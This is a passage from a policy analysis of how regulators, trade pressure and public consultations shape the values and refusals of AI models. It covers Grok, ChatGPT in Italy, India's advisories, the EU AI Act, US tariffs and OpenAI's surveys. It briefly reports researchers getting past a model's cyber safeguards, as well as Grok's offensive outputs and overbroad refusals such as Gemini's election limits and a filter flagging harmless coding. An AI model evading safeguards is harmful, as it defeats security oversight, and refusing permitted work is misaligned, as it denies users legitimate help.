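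Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explained in a letter to a House of Lords committee that fines are hard to collect from foreign companies with no assets in Britain. Ofcom can ask a court to block a service only while the breach continues, so a company that shuts out British users can leave its fine unpaid without risking a block. X has more to lose than an obscure website, but Ofcom's power over X still depends mainly on the company's wish to stay in Britain.

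The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January into whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a closely related system, so X had no right to leave it out. The Commission's case was still open in early December. X is also contesting an earlier fine of €120 million with the support of the American government (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

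French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a criminal investigation. A criminal case can frighten executives more than a fine can, but it punishes past conduct, and the court does not have to say how the model should behave afterwards.

### Italy, Turkey and India

Italy had used a similar method against ChatGPT almost three years earlier. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models, told them too little about it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI itself then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante set its conditions in April, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

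OpenAI published more information about training and gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data. It also asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's permission. These changes affected people's control over their data but did not change the model's opinions or refusals. The Garante had also complained that ChatGPT stated falsehoods about people. OpenAI replied that it could not yet correct such errors and offered to delete the information instead. The Garante fined the company €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

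DeepSeek was harder to pressure because it would rather leave Italy than negotiate. When the Garante asked in January 2025 what data DeepSeek collected, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January, by which time the app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Italians could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models.

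Italy's competition authority had more success with a smaller demand. In January 2026 it closed a consumer protection case after DeepSeek committed to clearer warnings that its model can invent facts. DeepSeek could do this by changing a few lines of text around the model.

In July 2025 Grok answered Turkish users on X with vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and others, including Atatürk, the republic's founder. Turkish prosecutors opened an investigation, and on 9 July a court in Ankara ordered internet authorities to block the offending posts. The order covered about 50 posts, although early reports described it as a ban on Grok.

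xAI had recently given Grok a hidden instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and that week Grok also praised Hitler in English. The company deleted the instruction on 8 July, the day before the Turkish order. The worldwide outcry over antisemitism is therefore a better explanation for the change than anything Turkey did. The Turkish court removed particular answers and left the model alone.

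India's government objected to a political answer too. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini's reply was that some experts had described his policies as fascist, but its answer about Donald Trump was more guarded. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said the answer about Modi broke India's IT rules. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem.

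In an advisory on 1 March, the ministry told online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indians. It also told them to prevent bias and discrimination, avoid threatening the integrity of elections, and report on their compliance within 15 days. Start-ups and investors protested, and Chandrasekhar said within days that the permission requirement was meant for large platforms. Lawyers questioned whether a ministry could create a licensing system by letter.

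A new advisory on 15 March dropped the need for permission, the government's strongest control, after two weeks, along with the compliance report. It kept the instructions on bias and elections, and told platforms to label unreliable models. Google had already announced on 12 March that it was restricting which questions about Indian elections Gemini would answer, and it later applied similar limits in other countries with elections. Google described this as caution, and the American elections gave it a separate reason to set limits, but the row over Modi probably made refusing to answer more attractive. When a regulator complains about one slanted answer, the developer may respond by making its model refuse the whole subject.

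The surviving wording on bias is the closest India has come to telling developers how to treat caste. Neither advisory defined a test or specified how large a difference in how a model treats Dalit and dominant-caste names would count as bias. Without that, campaigners cannot easily disprove a company's claim that it complies.

### Laws written for AI

Unlike blocks, which respond to a scandal, AI laws impose duties in advance. Some of these duties govern what a model may produce, but most are procedural, such as testing the model, publishing information about it or appointing a local representative. A developer can run every test the law requires and still release a model with the values it prefers.

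| Law | Duties of process | Duties about content |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents, a public summary of training data, a representative in the EU, and labels on AI output. The most powerful models also need risk assessments, adversarial tests and reports of serious incidents. | No realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without consent, and no child sexual abuse material |
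| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Notices and labels, a local representative for large foreign companies, and risk management for very powerful models and high-impact uses such as hiring | No general rule on what a model may say |
| Brazil's Bill 2338, as the Senate passed it | Impact assessments for high-risk uses, and rights to an explanation and human review | Protection from unlawful discrimination, and a ban on systems for making child sexual abuse material |
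| India's amended IT rules | Labels and embedded markers on synthetic media | Fast removal of unlawful material |

The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

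These powers would let a regulator find out where a fault comes from, which outside researchers seldom can. But the EU's voluntary code of practice, which shows developers one way to comply, names four risks that they must always assess: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them. Developers must also consider other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they make the first judgement about which ones their models pose. The Act has stricter rules on bias for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027.

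After the Grok scandal, the EU set a firmer rule on sexual images by adding a ban to the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026) and covers the sale and use of systems that make such images. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A general image tool can stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards, such as systems that detect abuse (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

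A content rule like this is easier to test than a general duty to manage risk, because anyone can ask the tool for a forbidden image of themselves, without consenting to it, and record the result. The rule is harder to enforce than to test. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still available in the EU the day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge the ban, but small sites can move and change names more easily than X can. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new provision when it had yet to enforce the Digital Services Act against X.

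South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. A large developer would barely notice such a fine. The local representative may prove more useful, because officials and complainants have somebody in Seoul to contact. The law also requires companies to tell people when they use AI for high-impact decisions. A job applicant in Korea might therefore learn that a model had assessed her, while an applicant in India often would not.

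Brazil's Senate approved its AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Much of the bill concerns individual rights. For example, a person refused a loan by an AI system could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a human review it. Like the exceptions that Indian campaigners won over Aadhaar, this could help one applicant without correcting the model. But repeated successful challenges would give a regulator the evidence it needs.

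India has no general AI law. In guidelines published in November 2025, the government recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary measures for now. In February 2026 it amended the IT rules to give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after an order from a court or the government. They have two hours to remove intimate images after the victim complains. A platform that misses these deadlines can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post.

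The government had already used that threat in the Grok affair. It wrote to X on 2 January 2026, demanding a review of the chatbot within 72 hours. Indian officials later said that X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. India got posts removed without imposing a block, but removing posts does not stop the model from producing more.

### When one country's rule reaches everyone

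Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the name "Brussels effect" to the way companies apply EU rules to customers everywhere. No treaty makes them do it. A company may simply find it cheaper to make one product that meets the strictest rule than to make a different product for each market. Bradford gives five conditions:

- The market is too large for the company to abandon.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
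- It chooses strict rules.
- The rules protect something that cannot move away, such as consumers.
- The company cannot easily divide its product between markets.

The last condition is the doubtful one for AI. Developers would find it expensive to maintain separate model parameters for each country, but they can vary filters and hidden instructions cheaply. They will therefore probably comply with local rules through filters where they can, and change the model for everyone only where filters are not enough or the change suits them anyway.

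OpenAI made three changes during its dispute with Italy: an age question for Italians, an objection form for Europeans, and a setting that let users worldwide keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI did not attribute the worldwide setting to Italy, but introduced it three days before ChatGPT returned there. The setting also appealed to customers elsewhere, while an age question would only have annoyed them.

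Grok fits this pattern less neatly. X applied its ban on editing photographs everywhere, although it could have limited the ban to a few countries, as it did for newly generated images. The European Commission's investigation of Grok was not the cause, since it opened 12 days later. More likely, X applied the ban everywhere because governments in Asia, Europe and California had all objected to the editing at once, and very few customers would publicly defend it. X used geographical limits only for images that some countries allow.

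Regulators may encourage the narrower response. When Ofcom opened its case, it pointed out that platforms can protect people in Britain without stopping users elsewhere from seeing the same content, according to NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. This approach respects other countries' laws, but it does not fully protect a British woman whose picture someone edits and shares abroad. Like the Dalit applicant in New Jersey, she needs the change to apply outside the country that made the rule.

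Rules that require developers to test models or disclose information have effects abroad more easily than rules about what models may say. When a developer tests a model for the European Commission, it also tests the model Indians use, and a researcher in Delhi can read a summary of training data published for Europeans. Neither requirement makes the developer correct the problems that the test or the summary reveals.

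A strict rule can also drive a company out. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its open-weight models that handle images from the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment, and DeepSeek chose to deny that it operated in Italy. Bradford's first condition explains why smaller countries should worry most about this. Malaysia could block Grok for 12 days without much risk of losing it for good, because X wanted to keep its users there. A small country that demanded expensive retraining might lose the model.

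The effect of a caste rule would depend as much on how developers complied as on the size of India's market. A developer could add an instruction about surnames to its own app for Indian users, but that would not reach the tools that employers build on its model. A law requiring those tools to pass a paired test would be more likely to lead the developer to correct the model itself, which would also help applicants in London. Indians can benefit from a European rule in the same way, but other people's representatives make that rule, and Indians have no more say over it than over the developer's own decisions.

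### Censorship and lost access

Governments can use the same powers to protect women from fake pornography and to protect a president from insults. In Turkey, insulting the president is a crime punishable by up to four years in prison. Internet providers follow a blocking order whatever the reason for it, and a developer that builds a filter for one government will find it harder to tell the next government that no such filter exists. Chinese models show how extensive such filtering can become when a government has lasting control over developers.

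Regulators answer that they are enforcing ordinary laws by limited means. Malaysia called its block temporary and "preventive and proportionate", Michigan Public (2026) reported. Ofcom, quoted in Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, says it "is not a censor" because it judges whether platforms have taken suitable steps against illegal content and does not tell them which posts or accounts to remove. It needs a court order to block a site, and it expects to seek one rarely because of the effect on free expression.

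This answer works well for Britain but less well for countries where courts seldom refuse the government, and Turkey's order came from a court too. A better way to tell the cases apart is by who suffers the harm. A woman in a fake nude picture is an identifiable victim who never consented, and the rule protects her whatever her politics. Erdoğan and Modi are powerful men whom voters need to be able to discuss. By that standard, a rule against caste discrimination in hiring is closer to the Grok blocks, while a rule on how a model should describe caste politics is closer to Turkey's order.

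Blocks also harm people who did nothing wrong. A student in Jakarta who used Grok for homework lost it along with everyone else. The best evidence on this harm comes from David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky's (2023) study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, which compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban. It then recovered, partly because the ban was easy to evade, and more Italians began using tools that get around blocks.

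Evasion also makes the block less protective, because someone determined to make a fake nude image of a classmate can use the same tools to get around it. The block still puts pressure on the company, which loses casual users and advertisers. Regulators could have done less damage by requiring X to switch off only Grok's image features in their countries until independent tests showed that the safeguards worked.

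## Pressure from the developer's government

A government that blocks or regulates a foreign model risks retaliation from the developer's government. The United States can put tariffs on that country's exports, which would hurt garment makers and farmers who have nothing to do with AI. It can also cut off access to the model, as it did worldwide for almost three weeks in June 2026.

### Tariffs as a reply to regulation

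In February 2025, President Trump issued a memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (The White House, 2025), stating that the United States will respond with tariffs and other measures if a foreign government places a discriminatory or disproportionate fine, tax or other burden on American companies. The memorandum also ordered an inquiry into whether EU or British rules lead American companies to "undermine freedom of speech and political engagement or otherwise moderate content", and called for a formal process for American businesses to report foreign rules that harm them. An American developer that objects to an order from the Indian government can therefore ask the US government for help, but Indians who wanted the order have no equivalent option.

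The main legal tool is section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate a foreign practice and retaliate. The memorandum's first targets were digital services taxes, which fall on the revenue of large online companies. Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on 27 June 2025, and two days later Canada said it would scrap the tax to restart the talks.

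Trump has used similar pressure over online speech. In July 2025 he announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods in a letter that complained about the prosecution of Brazil's former president, Jair Bolsonaro, and about Brazilian court orders to American social media companies. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. It also barred four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

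### What Malaysia and Indonesia signed

Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia signed a similar one in February 2026. Both countries promised not to discriminate against American digital services and to let business data cross "trusted borders", which limits data localisation.

The clause that matters most for AI concerns market-access conditions. According to the text in World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026), Indonesia may not make American companies transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" in return for permission to do business. Malaysia accepted the same ban but negotiated more room for itself, as Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* shows:

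| What the digital chapter expressly protects | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the government's own purchases | Yes | Yes |
| Access to source code for a specific investigation or court case | Yes | Yes |
| Orders to modify source code so that software obeys the law | Yes | No |
| Access to software used in critical infrastructure | Yes | No |
| Rules that protect the financial system | Yes | No |
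| A general "right to regulate in the public interest" | Yes | No |

The clause would still let either government run a paired test on a chatbot, because the test requires nothing secret. It would be a bigger obstacle to a regulator that wanted every developer to hand over its training records before launch. It could hinder even a specific investigation, because the exception covers source code and the algorithms expressed in it, while a model's behaviour depends largely on its parameters. A developer could argue that its parameters are proprietary knowledge, which the clause protects, rather than source code, which investigators may see.

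The United States can take action under American law if it thinks either country has broken its promises. It can also end its agreement with a country and restore its April 2025 tariffs if that country signs a trade deal elsewhere that threatens essential American interests. The day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court weakened the threat to restore those tariffs by ruling that the emergency-powers law behind them did not authorise them. The United States can still threaten tariffs under Section 301, which is a separate law.

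Both countries also gave up specific rules. Malaysia agreed to stop requiring American social media and cloud companies to pay into a domestic fund, a contribution that SoyaCincau, a Malaysian technology site, put at 6%. According to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including cybersecurity*, Malaysia also agreed to repeal or permanently suspend a directive to redirect web-address lookups through local servers. The directive would have made blocked sites harder to reach, but the government had already shelved it in 2024 after domestic protests. American pressure therefore better explains why Malaysia agreed to drop the directive permanently than why it first shelved it.

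In an agreement with the United States, Indonesia promised not to require American platforms to support local news organisations, for example by sharing profits. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that many people thought this clashed with a 2024 presidential regulation. The agreement makes the American role clear, but Indonesia still has to change its rules. The agreement takes effect 90 days after both governments confirm that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date.

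Malaysia still blocked Grok less than three months after signing. A ban on fake sexual images can apply to every company and need not discriminate against American ones. A rule that covered only the most powerful models would be harder to defend, because almost all of its targets outside China would be American.

### The talks with India

India has put off the same questions. In February 2026, it and the United States promised to address "discriminatory or burdensome practices and other barriers to digital trade" as part of a full trade agreement, according to the Press Information Bureau's *United States India Joint Statement* (2026). The White House then went further, announcing in a fact sheet that India would remove its digital services taxes. But India had already abolished them, as Financial Express's *India to scrap digital tax, ease online trade rules* (2026) pointed out.

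The White House soon deleted the reference to these taxes, according to a news agency report carried by TaxTMI. A senior Indian official quoted in *India-US trade deal* (Surabhi, 2026) said that digital trade was not part of the interim deal and would be negotiated later.

American pressure probably contributed to the end of at least one tax. India dropped a 6% levy on online advertising on 1 April 2025, the day before Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. It had dropped a 2% levy on foreign e-commerce companies in August 2024, before Trump returned to office, so his threats cannot explain that decision. However, the United States had investigated that levy under section 301 during his first term.

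India conceded less on data. In March 2025, officials told Aryan and Mookerji (*No change likely in DPDP rules on data storage, cross-border data transfers*) that the draft localisation rule was unlikely to change, despite talks with American negotiators and objections from technology companies. The government kept it in the final rules. In June 2026, The Week's *The last mile home* reported that India and the United States were still discussing localisation, digital taxes and the regulation of online platforms.

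Brendan Lynch, who called India's ban on Mastercard "draconian" in 2021, is now the chief American negotiator. He held another round of trade talks in Delhi in the first week of December 2026. Business Standard's *India, US hold positive, forward-looking discussions on trade pact* (2026) reported that India's commerce ministry described the talks as positive. IANS's *India, US conclude fresh round of trade deal talks* (2026) reported that Indian exports could face tariffs of up to 25% without a deal and 17% with one.

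Nothing suggests that India would lose the lower tariff rate just for requiring hiring software to be tested for caste bias. But a minister who proposed such a test would have to reassure colleagues responsible for exports, and Dalit job applicants are not represented in the trade talks.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities.

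On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

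The order relied on export controls, which require a licence to send sensitive goods or technology abroad. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown, called this use of them novel. The Commerce Department had never treated access to a model as an export, and in three opinions since 2009 it had concluded that remote use of software was not one. The order applied to every foreign country, although one of the rules it cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the order at the time.

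India was Anthropic's second-largest market. The day before, Tata Consultancy Services had announced a partnership that would bring Claude to 50,000 of its employees, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Indian businesses could switch to an older Claude model, but those that had built around Fable had no notice and no one to appeal to. An Indian court could not have helped much, because Anthropic would have broken American law by restoring access.

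Americans also lost access to the models, but on 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after the department lifted the controls on both models. Before that, a customer with employees in Canada had sued the US government, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal powers.

The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described the suspension as the arrival of the long-feared "kill switch". It warned that hosting an American service in France might help in negotiations but would not stop Washington from turning the service off. India's data localisation rules would not have protected Indian users either. *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) reported that the suspension revived calls in India, Europe and elsewhere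 for countries to rely less on foreign models.

The dispute also changed how Fable behaves. Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. A programmer in Pune got a more restrictive product because of negotiations in Washington. Anthropic had found that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, which makes the security benefit look small.

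The government had a legitimate reason to worry about cyberattacks, and hospitals and banks abroad benefit if a model refuses to help hackers. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, but it argued that the June order was neither transparent nor based on technical facts.

Still, the United States got much more from Anthropic than Malaysia had got from X in January. Within three weeks it had secured a worldwide change, and its own researchers had tested the safeguards before and after that change. Anthropic also promised expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

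### Washington's rules on "woke AI"

The American government also uses its purchasing power to influence model values. Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model should not favour "ideological dogmas", and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one. Developers should not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

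The order cites an image generator that changed the race of popes and Vikings. If a model violates the order's principles, the agency can end the contract and charge the developer for removing the model.

These rules cover only what the government buys, so a developer could sell the government a separate version. But as with the Brussels effect, it may be cheaper to adjust the model for everyone. It is hard to tell whether this has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months of the order, but they were already working on the problem and have customers of every political view.

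The order could affect how a developer corrects caste bias, although it does not mention caste. It treats the manipulation of racial or sexual representation as part of the ideology it opposes, and an instruction to give imaginary engineers surnames from a wider range of castes would look rather similar to such manipulation. A requirement to give identical résumés the same score would fit more easily with the order's idea of neutrality.

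The US government has also pressured a developer over the limits it sets on government use of its models. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (Dey, Dastin and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The limit on domestic surveillance protects people in the United States. People abroad have at least as much reason to care about autonomous weapons, but they had no say in the dispute.

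### China's rules travel with its models

China regulates model output much more directly. Developers must register public chatbots with the government, and a 2024 technical standard sets out how to test them. The developer compiles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. The developer also compiles at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those, so it cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether. The standard also calls for developers to reject any source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, so the limits can affect what the model learns.

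A Chinese developer could legally train a less restricted model for export, but it would then have to maintain two models. Lu and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Other AI Race*, warn about censorship even in open-weight models. They report that DeepSeek became the most downloaded mobile app in 140 markets, including India and Brazil, within weeks of its release.

Lu and Winter-Levy want the United States to promote its AI exports more actively, partly because this would give Washington influence over other countries' rules on privacy and model safety. A country that switched from a Chinese supplier to an American one would therefore replace one government's influence with another's.

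### Countries that kept their rules

American pressure has often failed. In August 2025 the EU promised the United States it would address unjustified barriers to digital trade, but it kept the Digital Services Act and fined X under it that December. American officials and companies had also criticised the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and the EU has postponed those rules. But European companies had asked for a delay too, and the technical standards were not ready, so the postponement is weak evidence of American influence.

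Brazil did not back down either. In June 2025 its Supreme Court made platforms more responsible for illegal posts, and the ruling stayed in place despite the 50% tariff. In September, Brazil adopted a law to protect children online. Two months later, while Americans were complaining about grocery prices, Trump removed the extra tariff on Brazilian coffee, beef and other foods. Tariffs also cost the country that imposes them, which helps a government whose exports are hard to replace.

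India has different advantages. OpenAI and Anthropic both count it as their second-largest market, and in the February joint statement it said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods, including advanced chips, over five years. A smaller country can offer much less in return for keeping its rules.

A country's ability to resist this pressure depends on the content of its rule as well as the size of its market. American officials would struggle to present another country's action against Grok's fake nude images as an attack on American business, because several American states acted against the same images. A rule on how American models must describe caste politics would have fewer American supporters.

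## Public consultation on how models should behave

A developer can consult the public and change a model's values in response, without being forced to by a court order or a threat of tariffs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have consulted thousands of people since 2023, some of them in India. The changes that outsiders can trace to these consultations are small, such as one principle on disability and a clearer rule about political speeches. No developer has promised to adopt whatever the public chooses.

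### Anthropic's experiment with 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had members of the public write rules for a chatbot. They recruited a sample of 1,002 Americans that matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They could not balance the sample by race, and they screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

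The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, basing seven on principles Anthropic already used. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They cut "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because new training principles would not enable a model to do that.

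Next, software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 95% of group A and 50% of group B support a statement, and group A is three times as large, about 84% of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.475 (0.95 × 0.5). The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing list. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have just missed it, with a score of 0.72.

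The formula protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough from everyone else to form their own group. Dalits would make up about one in six people in a representative Indian sample. If the main disagreement were about free speech, the software might split them between the two groups, and their shared objections would have little effect on the result.

The team reworded the chosen statements as training instructions and trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. About half of the public's ideas also appeared in Anthropic's list, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test of stereotypes, and did about as well as the other model in mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing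 was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles.

In March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3, but it did not adopt the public's list as a whole. It replaced that constitution in January 2026, and readers can't tell how much of the public's contribution remains.

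### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI began by paying other people to design consultations. It announced a grant programme in May 2023 and received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts chose ten teams to receive $100,000 each.

The Meaning Alignment Institute asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond in three divisive situations, including a request for advice about abortion (*OpenAI x DFT*). Participants described the values a good answer should reflect and voted on which were wisest. *What are human values* (2024) reports that 89% felt the process represented them well, and the same share thought the outcome was fair even if their own value had not won.

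The teams also had problems that would matter more outside America. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that people recruited online were sometimes more optimistic about AI, and that most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, struggled to transcribe discussions because speech-recognition software worked badly in Tagalog and other local languages. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, so the results of a single survey may not stay reliable for long.

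In January 2024 OpenAI promised to build a system for feeding public input into its models, and set up a team to do it. By February 2025 it was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

### OpenAI's 2025 survey

OpenAI published its first full consultation on the Model Spec in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, Kenya, Japan and India. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

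OpenAI's researchers selected artificial prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and used AI models to write four answers to each. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings, and rated and wrote criteria for a good answer. Each person did this for between five and 20 prompts. OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

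The 80% figure compares the public's preferences with GPT-5's interpretation of the document, not with how ChatGPT behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 had already learned from data about human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The result also depends on which answers participants were given. If all four answers had given an imaginary engineer a dominant-caste surname, participants could not have ranked a fairer answer first.

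OpenAI tried two methods for turning disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought GPT-5's rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

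OpenAI's internal reviewers made the decisions. Besides the survey results, they considered the company's safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the survey could not reveal. OpenAI warned that it was less likely to change the higher-ranking rules, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, describes one of the proposals that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not:

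| What participants wanted | Decision | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Political writing for a general audience | Adopted as a clarification | The rule now covers any politician, party or campaign |
| Political messages tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Someone could use them to target individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards need more research and product work |

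The adopted change was modest, because the old text already allowed general political persuasion. In the October version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) clarified that a model may write a speech supporting a particular candidate. The model still may not write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities, or advise on turning Indian voters against their government. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also forbid campaigns from using its products for messages aimed at particular individuals or groups of voters, even if a person checks each message.

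A second change probably came from the survey. In its section on hateful content, the October version tells the model to help a user who wants to argue that "conversion therapy" for gay and transgender people is harmful. The same section of the April version (OpenAI, 2025) had no such example. Criticism of pseudoscience was one of the areas where participants had disagreed with the document.

### Thirty-seven people per country

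The survey is too small to show what people in most of the 19 countries wanted. If 330 of the 1,000 participants lived in the United States, the other 670 were spread across 18 countries, which is about 37 each. For a question that splits a random sample of 37 people evenly, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 37) ≈ 0.16

or 16 percentage points. If half of 37 Indians supported a rule, support among Indians as a whole could be anywhere from about 34% to 66%. The true uncertainty is greater, because people who volunteer for surveys and read English are not a random sample of India. A group of 37 would include about six Dalits if it matched the population. To bring the margin down to three points in every country, OpenAI would have needed about 1,070 people in each, or some 20,000 in all.

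The numbers for individual prompts are even smaller. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the criteria that participants wrote and rated, which OpenAI released in January 2026. The data cover 986 prompts, with an average of about 17 people for each, so a country with 37 participants would have supplied fewer than one person per prompt on average. Researchers can combine prompts to look for broad national differences, but they cannot tell what Indians thought about a particular answer.

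One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The participants, quite possibly none of whom had lived in Senegal, disagreed about how the model should answer. Some wanted it to leave out moral and religious comment, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or point out men's power over women.

OpenAI produced a shorter version of the data with up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. For the Senegal question, the criteria call for a neutral tone but also some discussion of gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

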